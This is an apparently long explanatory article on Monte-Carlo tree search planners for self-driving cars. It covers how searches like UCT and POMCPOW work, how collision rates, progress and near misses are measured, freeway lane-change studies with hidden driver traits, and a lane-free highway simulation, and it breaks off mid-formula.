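# Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Self-Driving Cars: Collision Rates, Speed and Failures in Dense Traffic

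## How tree search drives a car and how its driving is scored

Monte-Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses an action by simulating many possible futures, devoting most of the computation to the promising ones. It is best known from board games, where AlphaGo combined it with neural networks and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In a self-driving car, MCTS serves as the planner, the software between perception and control. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds. The planner uses that list to choose a path within a fraction of a second, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

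Tree search can work out what to do in a situation for which nobody wrote a rule. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from the self-driving company Motional, contrasts it with planners that imitate human drivers. These planners drive naturally most of the time but can struggle in emergencies, because recordings of ordinary driving contain so few of them. Search takes a lot of computing time, since the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the distance the planner looks ahead. Most of the evidence on MCTS in cars therefore comes from simulators. Tomov and colleagues' tests in Las Vegas are, to their knowledge, the first on public roads.

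Experimenters judge these planners mainly by how often the car collides and how fast it travels. Both measures depend heavily on what the experimenter chooses to count and on how the surrounding traffic behaves.

### Driving as a decision process

Before a computer can search for a good way to drive, someone has to state the problem in a form it can search. The usual form is a Markov decision process, which has four main parts. A state s describes the situation at one moment. An action a is something the ego vehicle (the car that the planner controls) can do. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the new state s′. A reward R(s, a, s′) is a number that scores the step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. The planner looks for the action with the highest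 expected sum of future rewards,

E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The planner of Tomov and colleagues is a simple example because it controls only speed and leaves steering to other software. Its state holds the position, speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle and of the car ahead, the speed limit, the point the car must not pass (such as a red light) and a clock. The planner chooses among five values of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from −2 to 2 metres per second cubed. Each choice lasts half a second and the planning horizon is eight seconds, so a plan consists of sixteen choices. This gives 5¹⁶, or roughly 150 billion, possible sequences, of which the planner has time to try about 400. With γ at 0.99, the last of the sixteen rewards still carries about 86 per cent of the weight of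 the first.

Other planners define the car's actions differently. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues, 2026) combines five forward accelerations with three sideways ones, for fifteen actions, and lets each car pick a new one every quarter of a second. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) uses whole manoeuvres as actions, such as changing lane or taking an exit, so a tree only five levels deep can reach past a junction. These coarser actions let the search look further ahead, but it loses fine control over how hard the car brakes within each manoeuvre.

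Most of the difficulty lies in the transition rule. Ordinary mechanics predicts the ego vehicle's own motion well enough, but the motion of other road users has to be guessed, and the three groups do this differently. Peridis and colleagues assume inside the search that neighbouring vehicles hold their current speed. Tomov and colleagues use the single most likely forecast from a neural network, which stays the same whatever the ego vehicle does. Albrecht and colleagues infer where each driver is probably heading, assign probabilities to the alternatives and sample from them. If the forecast is poor, the plan will be poor too, however good the search is and however much computing time it gets.

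### One iteration of the search

The tree starts as a single node, the present state. Each iteration extends it in four steps: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

Selection starts at the root and walks down the existing tree, picking an action at every node. The planner faces a dilemma here. It should examine the actions that look best so far, in order to estimate them accurately, but an action that looks bad after three tries may only have had bad luck. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed treating each node like a row of gambling machines with unknown payouts, a problem for which statisticians already had good rules. Their method, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), picks the action with the highest value of

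Q(s,a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) ).

Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that took action a in state s. N(s) is the number of visits to state s, and N(s,a) is the number of those visits in which the planner took action a. The square root is a bonus for actions tried less often. It shrinks as the planner tries an action and grows slowly while the planner tries the others. The constant C sets the weight of the bonus.

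Suppose results run from 0 to 1, C is 0.5, and the car has two options, braking and keeping its speed. After 20 iterations, the search has tried braking 5 times, with an average result of 0.60, and keeping speed 15 times, with an average of 0.70. The upper half of the table gives the scores at that point.

| Moment | Action | Tries | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 iterations | Brake | 5 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
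| After 20 iterations | Keep speed | 15 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| After 21 iterations | Brake | 6 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| After 21 iterations | Keep speed | 15 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.93 |

The planner selects braking, although its average is lower, because five tries give little evidence of its value. If that simulation returns only 0.30, the average for braking drops to 0.55, its bonus shrinks, and the planner tries keeping speed in the next iteration. If C were 0.1, the planner would have chosen to keep speed instead of braking. Several of the driving planners add a term to the formula that steers early iterations towards actions a neural network rates highly.

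Expansion comes next. When the walk reaches a state that the tree does not yet contain, the planner adds it as a new node.

Evaluation estimates how good the new node is. The common way is a rollout: a quick simulation from the new node to the end of the planning horizon, in which a simple fixed rule drives the ego vehicle. For cars the usual rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that traffic physicists devised to reproduce jams on German freeways. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set a car's acceleration to

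a [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)² ], with s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap s\* consists of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in T seconds, and an extra margin when it is catching up with the car ahead. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable rate of braking. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* suggests 2 metres for s₀ and 1.5 seconds for T, and notes that real drivers sometimes keep 0.8 seconds or less.

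Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, its driver would like to do 15, and a and b are 1 and 2 metres per second squared. Behind another car at the same speed, its desired gap is 17 metres, and at that gap it barely brakes, at 0.2 metres per second squared. If a vehicle cuts in at half that distance, the braking rises to 3.2. If that vehicle is also 4 metres per second slower, the formula gives 12.6, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage, even though braking at about 1 would avoid contact as long as the other vehicle held its speed. Treiber and colleagues describe the model as collision-free, which is true for a car coming up behind another if its brakes can deliver the deceleration the formula gives. Driving experiments use the same formula as the rule for rollouts, to control the surrounding cars, and as a simple planner to compare with MCTS.

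Backup carries the result up the tree. Every action on the path gets one more visit, and its value becomes the average result over all its visits. A simulated crash six seconds ahead therefore lowers the value of the choice the car is about to make. Averaging also counts bad continuations that the planner would never take. Albrecht and colleagues instead value an action by the best continuation found below it, assuming that the car will find that continuation when it gets there.

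When time runs out, the planner takes the action at the root with the most visits or the highest average. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of picking a wrong action falls to zero as the number of iterations grows without limit. Their theorem concerns the best action in the simulated world, and it provides little assurance about a search that stops after a few hundred iterations.

The car then carries out only the beginning of its plan before planning again with fresh sensor data. Tomov and colleagues want ten plans a second and regard any delay above 100 milliseconds as unacceptable, while Albrecht and colleagues plan once a second, with 30 simulations each time. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 1.5 metres between plans at the faster rate and 15 metres at the slower one. With frequent replanning, an error in the forecast for five seconds ahead hardly matters if the planner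 corrects it in the next tenth of a second, but replanning cannot undo a commitment such as pulling out into a junction.

### Where safety enters

Most planners discourage crashes through a collision penalty, a large negative reward, which lets them trade safety for speed. If hurrying gains 2 points and a crash loses 100, the best plan is to hurry whenever the estimated chance of a crash is below 2 per cent; a penalty of 10,000 lowers that threshold to 0.02 per cent and may leave the car waiting at every junction. Albrecht and colleagues give a reward of −1 both to a crash and to a simulation that reaches the maximum depth without reaching a destination, so their search ranks a stalled plan no higher than a crashed one. Other designers remove unsafe branches or finished trajectories before the planner can choose them. This protection is only as good as the forecast behind the check, and Tomov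 and colleagues found that a strict filter may leave only awkward ways of driving. An algorithm named Threshold UCT instead sets a limit on risk, for example an estimated crash probability of at most one in a thousand, and seeks speed only within that limit. Removal and risk limits are both safety constraints, which the planner must respect whatever speed it would gain by breaking them.

### Counting collisions

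A collision rate is the number of collisions divided by some measure of exposure, and the choice of measure affects how serious the rate seems. If a planner crashes in 10 of 1,000 simulated scenarios, each 20 seconds long, at an average speed of 10 metres per second, its collision rate is 1 per cent per scenario, almost two per hour, or one every 20 kilometres. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives a rate for American drivers of about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 850,000 kilometres or so. Comparing the two is unfair to the planner if the experimenter picked the scenarios for their difficulty, as many do. For the same reason, a rate per scenario can't be converted into a forecast for the road.

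In some experiments, every car on the road runs the planner, so collisions are naturally counted per vehicle. Twelve collisions among 12,000 vehicles is a rate of one per thousand vehicles. If each vehicle drives only 500 metres, as in the simulations of Peridis and colleagues, that is one collision per 500 kilometres driven. Because every collision involves two vehicles, the number of vehicles that crashed is twice the number of collisions.

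Experimenters also differ over which collisions to blame on the planner. In one set of simulations, Tomov and colleagues count only at-fault collisions, those that the ego vehicle could have avoided by slowing down. In practice, these are roughly the collisions at its front end. This rule is reasonable when a simulated car drives into the back of a stationary one, but it can also hide bad driving. Albrecht and colleagues tested a version of their planner that relies on its single best guess about where each driver is going. When they made another car slow as if to turn off and then accelerate straight on, this version collided in 2 to 3 per cent of runs. Every time, the other car ran into the ego vehicle. A count of front-end impacts could have missed all these collisions, even though the ego vehicle had pulled out because of a wrong guess.

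### Speed, progress and near misses

Average speed is the simplest measure of how quickly a car gets through traffic, but it needs a reference, because 8 metres per second is fast in a queue and slow on an empty avenue. Progress is the distance the car covers along the route, usually divided by the distance a human driver covered in the same situation. A value of 0.90 means the planner got nine-tenths as far as the human. Delay is the extra time a trip takes compared with a standard, such as the same trip on an empty road. None of these measures distinguishes skilful driving from speeding, so Tomov and colleagues record speed-limit violations separately.

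Readers need a planner's collision rate and driving times from the same runs, because a planner can avoid collisions simply by being very cautious. Such planners appear regularly as baselines. One that Albrecht and colleagues tested waits at junctions until every oncoming vehicle with priority has passed. It would look excellent in a table of collisions alone, but it took 16.8 seconds on average to merge between cars at a busy junction. Their full planner took 10.8 seconds because it inferred that a stopping driver was leaving a gap. The fastest at that junction, at 10.4 seconds, was a version that trusts its best guess, but it collided when a driver did something odd. Some experimenters plot collisions and driving times against each other as a Pareto curve, and some benchmarks merge them into a single score.

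Collisions are rare with any decent planner, so researchers also count near misses, using surrogate safety measures. The time gap is commonly the distance to the car ahead divided by the ego vehicle's speed, so a gap of 15 metres at 15 metres per second is one second. Definitions vary, and in some of their simulations Tomov and colleagues use the name for the projected time to collision with nearby road users. The two measures can disagree completely, because a car following one second behind another at the same speed has a short time gap but no projected collision. Where paths cross, researchers use post-encroachment time, which is the interval between one road user leaving a patch of road and another arriving there. If a car reaches a crossing point 0.8 seconds after a cyclist has cleared it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

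Hard braking is the easiest of these measures to record and the most ambiguous. Tomov and colleagues log a "brake tap" whenever the car brakes so abruptly that jerk exceeds 4.25 metres per second cubed. A planner may brake hard because it detected a hazard late or because it reacted to a hazard that wasn't there. It may also have responded correctly to a vehicle that cut in, in which case the tap is evidence that it avoided a collision. Surrogates are useful because they occur often enough to compare planners after a few hours of driving, but experimenters have to assume how many near misses correspond to one crash.

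### Traffic that reacts and traffic that does not

The simulator that tests a planner is separate from the quick simulations inside its search, and it needs a way to move the other cars. In log replay, those cars repeat movements that sensors recorded on a real road. Log replay is attractive because the movements come from human drivers, but the replayed cars do not respond to the ego vehicle. If the planner drives a little more slowly than the human did in the recording, the car behind hits it. Tomov and colleagues keep their replay runs to 20 or 30 seconds to limit the drift from the recording, and they treat rear-end collisions much more as a sign of slow driving than of danger. Replayed cars also never brake to let the ego vehicle in, so a confident merge that would succeed on a real street can end in a crash.

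In reactive simulation, the other cars respond to the planner's car. Albrecht and colleagues use hand-written rules to choose the other cars' manoeuvres and IDM to keep their distance, while Peridis and colleagues give every vehicle its own tree search. Reactive traffic removes the unrealistic rear-end collisions but introduces a different bias, because simulated drivers who always brake in time prevent crashes that a planner would otherwise cause by cutting in. Tomov and colleagues report that planners trained among simple reactive cars don't learn to avoid being hit from behind, while those trained among replayed cars become too cautious about it. The same planner can therefore have quite different collision rates in the two kinds of test, so comparing rates between papers that use different kinds has little value.

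How closely the simulated traffic matches the planner's forecast also matters. If the surrounding cars follow IDM and the search also predicts them with IDM, the planner has an advantage because it uses the same model that controls them. Peridis and colleagues avoid this advantage. Their search assumes that neighbouring cars hold their speed, while the cars in the simulator constantly accelerate, brake and move sideways.

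### What zero collisions can prove

Many experiments on tree search report no collisions. Statisticians judge such results with the rule of three, which says that if an event did not occur in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when n times p is about 3, and any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Medical reviewers use the rule for drug side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for them, recommends it for samples above 30. The guide also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm, and it is reasonable to ask the same about counts of at-fault collisions.

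A hundred scenarios without a collision are therefore consistent with a true collision rate of up to 3 per cent, and a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent. The cautious version of the planner from Albrecht and colleagues had no collisions with the unpredictable driver, against 2 to 3 per cent for the version that acts on its best guess. They ran 100 instances of each scenario in their main tests. If they ran as many here, a planner with a true collision rate of 2 per cent would still have had about a 13 per cent chance of completing one such scenario's 100 runs without a collision. The direction of the result is plausible and the explanation is good, but the numbers alone are weak evidence of a difference.

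Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles on real roads without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. This calculation also requires independent trials. Scenarios cut from a single drive, or vehicles in the same simulated traffic jam, resemble each other, so a thousand of them may provide only as much information as a few dozen independent trials.

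The same arithmetic applies inside the planner. Suppose that keeping speed leads to a crash in one future out of 10,000. A search with 400 rollouts has only a 4 per cent chance of sampling that crash, even if every rollout follows the dangerous action. For a 95 per cent chance it would need about 30,000. When a crash does appear, the search overestimates the risk, because one crash in 400 rollouts is 25 times the true rate. The car may then brake for no visible reason and, a tenth of a second later, stop braking after a new set of rollouts.

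In dense traffic, any particular rare future is unlikely, but there are so many that one of them often happens. If each of eight nearby cars might plausibly do three things, there are 6,561 combinations before counting the ego vehicle's own actions, and a planner that tries a few hundred will leave most of them unexamined. Random sampling gives each combination some chance of being tried. Albrecht and colleagues sample the other drivers' goals anew in each of their 30 simulations, so a search misses a goal with a probability of 3 per cent about 40 per cent of the time. In the planner of Tomov and colleagues, the surrounding cars follow the single most likely forecast in every iteration. If that forecast keeps the neighbouring car in its lane, the search will never encounter a cut-in, however many iterations it runs.

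## Freeway lane changes among drivers whose intentions are hidden

Sampling several forecasts of a neighbouring car helps only if the planner has a rough estimate of how likely each one is. On a freeway, sensors measure the position and speed of the car in the next lane, but they cannot detect whether its driver will make room. *Hi-Drive* (2024) gives the example of a car that drifts slowly towards the lane boundary. Its driver may be about to change lanes, making space for someone else, or habitually reckless.

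Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, measured how much a tree search improves when it accounts for such hidden differences between drivers. Their simulator is simple, but they compared planners across a range of trade-offs between safety and efficiency. All the planners use the same basic search, so differences in their performance come mainly from how each one handles uncertainty about other drivers.

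### Three lane changes in a kilometre

The ego vehicle starts in the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway and has to reach the leftmost lane within 1,000 metres. Every 0.75 seconds it decides whether to speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and whether to move left, move right or stay in lane. These choices combine into nine actions, and braking is a tenth. At 33 metres per second, the speed a typical driver in the simulation wants, driving the kilometre takes about 30 seconds, or 40 decisions. The search also extends up to 40 steps ahead.

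A lane change takes only 1.5 seconds, so the hard part is finding a gap. The simulator allows up to ten vehicles between 50 metres behind the ego vehicle and 50 metres ahead of it. Spread evenly over four lanes, ten vehicles would be 40 metres apart in each lane, while a typical driver wants a gap of 52 metres at that speed. When the road is full, the ego vehicle can hardly get across unless another driver gives way.

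The other drivers set their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model and change lanes by a rule called MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane change"). A MOBIL driver first checks that the move would not force the car behind in the new lane to brake harder than a safe limit. The driver then moves over if

(ã_c − a_c) + p [ (ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o) ] > Δa.

Here a is a car's acceleration if the driver stays in the lane, and ã is its acceleration if the driver changes lanes. The subscripts c, n and o stand for the driver's own car, the new follower and the old follower. The politeness p, between 0 and 1, sets how much the driver cares about the other two cars, and Δa is the smallest gain for which the driver will change lanes.

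Eight parameters in these two models describe a driver's behaviour, and the ego vehicle cannot observe any of them. The most aggressive drivers prefer a speed of 38.9 metres per second and a one-second gap to the car ahead, and have a politeness of 0. The most timid prefer 27.8 metres per second and a two-second gap, and have a politeness of 1. Each driver's parameters stay fixed during a run and no driver is heading for an exit, so the planner has to infer only fixed traits. Sunberg and Kochenderfer name the absence of changing intentions as a weakness of the study.

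### Why nobody crashes

No collision can happen in this simulation. The simulated drivers always brake in time, and the simulator shrinks the random noise in their acceleration whenever the noise might make a crash unavoidable. At each step, the planner calculates the highest acceleration at which the ego vehicle could still stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked to a standstill at the physical limit of 8 metres per second squared. It then discards every action above that limit and every lane change that leads to a crash.

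Sunberg and Kochenderfer give two reasons for this design. They found no suitable model of how human drivers behave just before a crash, and they expect a real car to have a separate low-level system for preventing crashes. Instead of collisions, they count the share of runs in which any vehicle, not only the ego vehicle, brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared or drops below 15 metres per second, since driving slowly on a freeway is also hazardous. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017), a precursor to the study, cites a record of 1.2 million miles in which self-driving cars were not legally responsible for any accident. Those cars still had more accidents than the average conventional vehicle, because of accidents for which they were not responsible.

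Counting every vehicle is a strength of the measure, since a planner cannot improve its score by shifting the danger to the car behind. However, a reckless merge that might cause a crash on a real road is recorded here only as a hard brake. The measure also does not distinguish braking at 4.1 metres per second squared from an emergency stop at 8, or a run with one hard brake from a run with five. Some of the braking may have little to do with the ego vehicle, because the other drivers change lanes as well.

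### Beliefs about other drivers

When part of the state is hidden, the Markov decision process becomes a partially observable one, or POMDP. It has two extra parts: a set of possible observations o, and an observation model Z(o | s, a, s′), the probability of observing o after action a has led from state s to s′. The planner can no longer base its choice on the state, so it uses a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

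b′(s′) ∝ Σ_s Z(o | s, a, s′) T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

A possible state becomes more probable if it was likely to follow from the old belief and if it fits the latest sensor readings.

Computing this sum exactly takes too long, so Sunberg and Kochenderfer use a particle filter. For each nearby car, the filter keeps up to 5,000 particles, each a complete guess at that driver's traits. At every step, it predicts the car's next speed and lane from each guess. It gives a guess less weight the larger the error in predicted speed, and cuts the weight to a twentieth if the predicted lane is wrong. It then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights.

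Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second on an open road. By the IDM formula, the most timid driver would decelerate at 0.3 metres per second squared, and the most aggressive would accelerate at 1.3. After one step their speeds would differ by 1.2 metres per second, which is easy to see. But driving on an open road gives no evidence about the driver's politeness or the gap they keep behind another car, which are the traits that matter when the ego vehicle tries to move in.

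### How POMCPOW searches

The planner also has to account for what it will observe later, because a good plan may be to edge forward, watch how the other driver responds and then decide. An older algorithm, POMCP, accounts for later observations by building a tree whose branches alternate between actions and observations. Each iteration samples one possible hidden state from the current belief and simulates the future as if that state were the true one.

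POMCP fails when observations are continuous. Two simulations never produce exactly the same speeds and positions, so every iteration creates a new branch and the tree never grows beyond one level. Progressive widening addresses this by capping the number of branches from a node at kN^α, where N is the number of visits to that node. The freeway study used k = 4.5 and α = 0.1, which gives a cap of between five and six branches after 10 visits and about nine after 1,000. When a node is at its cap, iterations follow existing branches, so the tree can grow deeper.

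That repair creates a subtler fault. Each branch contains only the one guess that created it, so from the second level down, the search treats the other drivers' traits as known exactly and assigns no value to learning more about them. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) identified this fault and proved it for a slightly modified version of the algorithm.

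The solution is POMCPOW, short for partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening. Each time the search follows an existing branch, it adds the newly simulated state to that branch, weighted by the probability that this state would have produced the branch's observation. It then draws a state from the branch's weighted collection and continues from there. For example, if the branch for "the car behind eased off" holds a polite driver with weight 0.8 and a selfish one with weight 0.1, the search will continue with the polite driver eight times out of nine and with the selfish one the rest of the time.

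This matters a great deal when an agent has to go out of its way to get information. In one test, an agent must stop exactly at a target but can find out where it is only by first walking away from the target into the light. POMCPOW scored 56.1 on average and the version without weights scored −7.3. On a freeway task much like the one in the 2020 study, they scored 30.9 and 29.6, each with a standard error of 0.9, so neither was clearly better. DESPOT, an algorithm that examines a limited number of random scenarios, did better than both, at 36.0. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's explanation is that a car learns about its neighbours by driving among them, so a deep, well-built tree helps more than a detailed belief inside it.

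### Five ways to treat a hidden trait

The 2020 study compares POMCPOW with four simpler planners, but not with DESPOT. It also includes an omniscient planner, which is given every driver's traits, as an upper bound on performance.

| Planner | Updates its view of each driver? | What the search assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical drivers | No | Every driver has the same normal traits |
| Random noise | No | Every driver gets new random traits at each step |
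| Average traits | Yes | Each driver has exactly the average of the current guesses |
| QMDP | Yes | Traits are uncertain now but known after one step |
| POMCPOW | Yes | Traits stay uncertain, and later observations narrow them |
| Omniscient | Not needed | The true traits |

The typical-driver planner is overconfident. It assumes that every driver will behave normally, so it will move in front of an aggressive one, and it does not revise that assumption after seeing how the driver behaves. The random-noise planner is too uncertain about each driver. Its simulations have the right overall mix of drivers, but a driver who has been courteous for ten seconds is as likely as any other to turn aggressive in the next 0.75 seconds, so observing drivers does not improve its predictions.

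QMDP comes closer to the full problem. It values each action under every guess about the other drivers' traits, assuming that the car will know those traits and act perfectly from then on, and then averages over the guesses. The name refers to Q, the value of an action, in the underlying fully observable MDP. QMDP overrates plans such as pulling alongside now and deciding in a moment, because the other driver's traits may still be unclear when the car has to decide.

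### Comparing whole curves

To run a search, the designer has to combine safety and efficiency into one reward. The car earns 1 for reaching the left lane in time. It loses λ at any step in which some vehicle brakes hard, and another λ if some vehicle is too slow. Nobody knows the correct λ. If two planners are compared at a single value, often one will reach the lane in time more frequently while the other causes less hard braking, and the choice between them then depends on how much the reader values safety. Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran each planner with λ at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, plotted the success rate against the rate of unsafe runs and joined the five points into an approximate Pareto curve. If one planner's curve is better along its whole length, that planner is better no matter how much the reader values safety.

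A weighted sum cannot find every worthwhile compromise. Imagine three ways of driving:

| Way of driving | Success | Unsafe runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90% | 40% | 0.90 − 0.40λ |
| Middling | 65% | 25% | 0.65 − 0.25λ |
| Timid | 50% | 10% | 0.50 − 0.10λ |

The middling way of driving is Pareto-optimal among the three, since neither of the others beats it on both counts. Yet no λ selects it, because bold driving scores higher than middling whenever λ is below 1.67 and timid driving scores higher whenever λ is above 1. On a plot, the middling point lies inside the straight line between the other two, and maximising a weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge of the set, its convex hull. The loss is smaller if the car may choose at random, since picking bold or timid with equal probability gives 70 per cent success with 25 per cent unsafe runs. Finding one fixed way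 of driving under a firm limit on risk requires another method, such as computing the Pareto curve inside the tree.

### What the curves show

Each point is based on 5,000 simulated runs, so the standard error of a success rate is at most 0.7 percentage points. The typical-driver planner often reached the left lane but caused many unsafe situations. The random-noise planner could be very safe, but it did not succeed in more than 80 per cent of runs at any weight. Sunberg and Kochenderfer report that POMCPOW typically halves the rate of unsafe situations or raises the success rate by 50 per cent compared with these two baselines.

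The "or" in that claim matters because a planner can use better knowledge to improve safety or efficiency, but may not get the full benefit of both at once. The 50 per cent must be a relative gain from a fairly low base, since a success rate above 67 per cent cannot grow by half. The halving applies to hard braking and slow driving among simulated drivers who never crash, so it is not evidence that collisions would halve.

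The 2017 forerunner, which had no distance limit, shows more concretely how much it helps to know about other drivers. Sunberg and colleagues measured the time the car took to reach the left lane and the number of hard brakes on the way, over 500 runs for each setting. At an average of 0.5 hard brakes per run, the omniscient planner arrived 9.0 seconds sooner than the typical-driver planner, a 50 per cent reduction. At an average time of 10 seconds, it caused 0.40 fewer hard brakes per run, also a 50 per cent reduction. Even with perfect knowledge, somebody braked hard about 0.4 times per ten-second crossing, which is very rough driving by everyday standards and a sign of how artificial the traffic is.

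These savings are an upper limit. When drivers' traits were unrelated to one another, a planner using POMCP closed about half the gap between the baseline and the omniscient planner. It ran 2,500 iterations per decision while the others ran 500, so some of its advantage may come from the longer search. The 2020 study lists a single iteration count, 1,000.

Some of the 2020 curves have kinks that a true Pareto curve could not have. In two places, raising the penalty to λ = 2 made a planner worse on both measures. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suspect that the heavier penalty made the car wait longer for a gap, which left more time for problems that its poor driver model could not predict. Hard brakes per kilometre fell in both cases, so whether a planner appears to have become safer can depend on whether the rate is measured per run or per kilometre.

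### When one trait reveals the others

The benefit of planning with beliefs depends heavily on how strongly drivers' traits are correlated. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested a population in which all eight traits are independent, one in which a single "aggressiveness" value determines all eight, and one in between, with a correlation of 0.75.

When drivers' traits were independent, QMDP clearly beat the average-trait planner and POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP, but POMCPOW still fell well short of the omniscient planner. When aggressiveness determined every trait, all three came close to the omniscient planner and hardly differed. This is because, as in the open-road example, cars spend most of their time near their desired speed, so a planner can estimate that trait quickly. If the traits are fully correlated, it can then infer following distance and politeness from desired speed.

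So a designer might not need POMCPOW. If fast drivers on real freeways are also the ones who follow closely and refuse to yield, a particle filter and an ordinary tree search would capture nearly all the benefit. If these traits vary more independently, POMCPOW is worth the added complexity, though it recovers only part of the loss. Simulations can't show which is true of real drivers, and the 2017 paper already called for measurements.

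### When the driver model is wrong

In the tests so far, the planner was given the correct distribution of driver traits, but Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested it with wrong ones. Misjudging the correlation between traits did little harm. Underestimating their range reduced success, both outright and relative to the omniscient planner. In these tests the true range was up to twice as wide as the planner's, with desired time gaps running from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds while the planner was still set for 1 to 2. The planner lost almost nothing when its range was too wide. Sunberg and Kochenderfer advise designers to assume more variety among drivers than they expect to meet.

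This advice is useful, but the test was an easy one because it changed only the numbers in the formulas. The simulated drivers, the search and the particle filter all still used IDM and MOBIL. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver model the primary weakness of their work, since traffic physicists built both formulas to reproduce large-scale traffic flow. No setting of the eight traits describes a driver who is distracted or who speeds up out of spite.

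Later researchers have tried to learn driver models from data. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* describes a planner that estimates how cooperative each freeway driver is before merging. Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2023) use learned predictions of other drivers in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction*. They also allow for sensor errors, whereas Sunberg and Kochenderfer assumed there were none.

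*Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct check on the assumed traits. The study used drone recordings of 190 merges at a highway ramp and fitted IDM separately to the driver behind the gap in each. The fitted time gap averaged 0.52 seconds when the merging car got in and 0.96 seconds when it had to fall in behind. Both averages are below the one second of Sunberg and Kochenderfer's most aggressive driver, and the lower one is at the edge of their stretched range. The comparison is loose, because the ramp traffic was much slower and a car that has just let someone in will naturally be close behind for a while. Still, it suggests that the error to worry about is the harmful kind, in which real drivers fall outside the expected range.

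The fits also show a problem with the formula. For the failed merges, the "comfortable" braking rate averaged 62 metres per second squared, which is more than six times the acceleration of gravity and far harder than any driver brakes. Recordings of about five seconds probably contain too little braking to estimate this rate reliably. A second formula, the velocity difference model, matched the recorded accelerations better.

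Li and colleagues use the better-fitting formula to predict other drivers in their tree search and IDM to control the cars in the test simulation, so the simulated drivers never behave exactly as the planner predicts. They report that the planner completed its lane changes without collisions. This is a harder test of model error than widening a range, although both formulas still describe attentive drivers who respond smoothly to the car in front. When fitting the spread of traits, Li and colleagues assumed that the traits are independent of one another, so their results cannot show whether a driver's speed predicts that driver's other traits.

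## A highway without lanes at three traffic densities

A planner can predict nearby vehicles more easily when every vehicle on the road runs the same software. Researchers at the Technical University of Crete have simulated such a highway without lanes. In *Lane-free Artificial-Fluid Concept for Vehicular Traffic*, Papageorgiou, Mountakis and colleagues (2019) proposed that automated vehicles should drive anywhere across the width of the road and "push" vehicles ahead of them from a distance, using sensors or communication, which they call nudging. They expect lane-free driving and nudging together to make driving smoother and safer and to increase road capacity.

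Peridis and colleagues ran a separate tree search in every vehicle on a highway without lanes. They varied the traffic flow, the number of search iterations and whether vehicles took account of those behind them, so their results show how much search a car needs as traffic gets denser.

The road is straight, 500 metres long and 10.2 metres wide, which is the width of a conventional three-lane highway according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Reward Function Design for Autonomous Driving in Lane-Free Traffic* (Karalakou, Troullinos and colleagues, 2023). Vehicles enter at 25 metres per second, each with a desired speed drawn at random between 25 and 35, and leave about 17 seconds later. At any moment the road holds about 26 vehicles when the flow is 5,400 an hour, about 47 at 9,400 and about 60 at 12,000. Three ordinary lanes could carry little more than 6,000 vehicles an hour if drivers kept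 the 1.5-second gap suggested for the Intelligent Driver Model, so the two heavier flows require vehicles to drive much closer together.

### Fifteen actions and three rewards

Each of the fifteen actions combines a forward acceleration of −5, −2, 0, 2 or 5 metres per second squared with a sideways acceleration of −1, 0 or 1. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree searches that use neural networks, found that the vast majority of these searches use fixed lists of actions like this one even where the real controls are continuous, which loses some precision.

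The search scores the state in which a rollout ends. If the vehicle has hit another, the penalty is −10/n, where n is the number of steps until the crash, so a crash on the next step gives −10 and one on the fifth step gives −2. Peridis and colleagues penalize later crashes less because such crashes are less likely to happen in practice. This is reasonable because the vehicle will have replanned several times by then.

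If the rollout ends without a crash, the vehicle earns a speed reward instead:

1 / ( |v − v_d| + 1 ),

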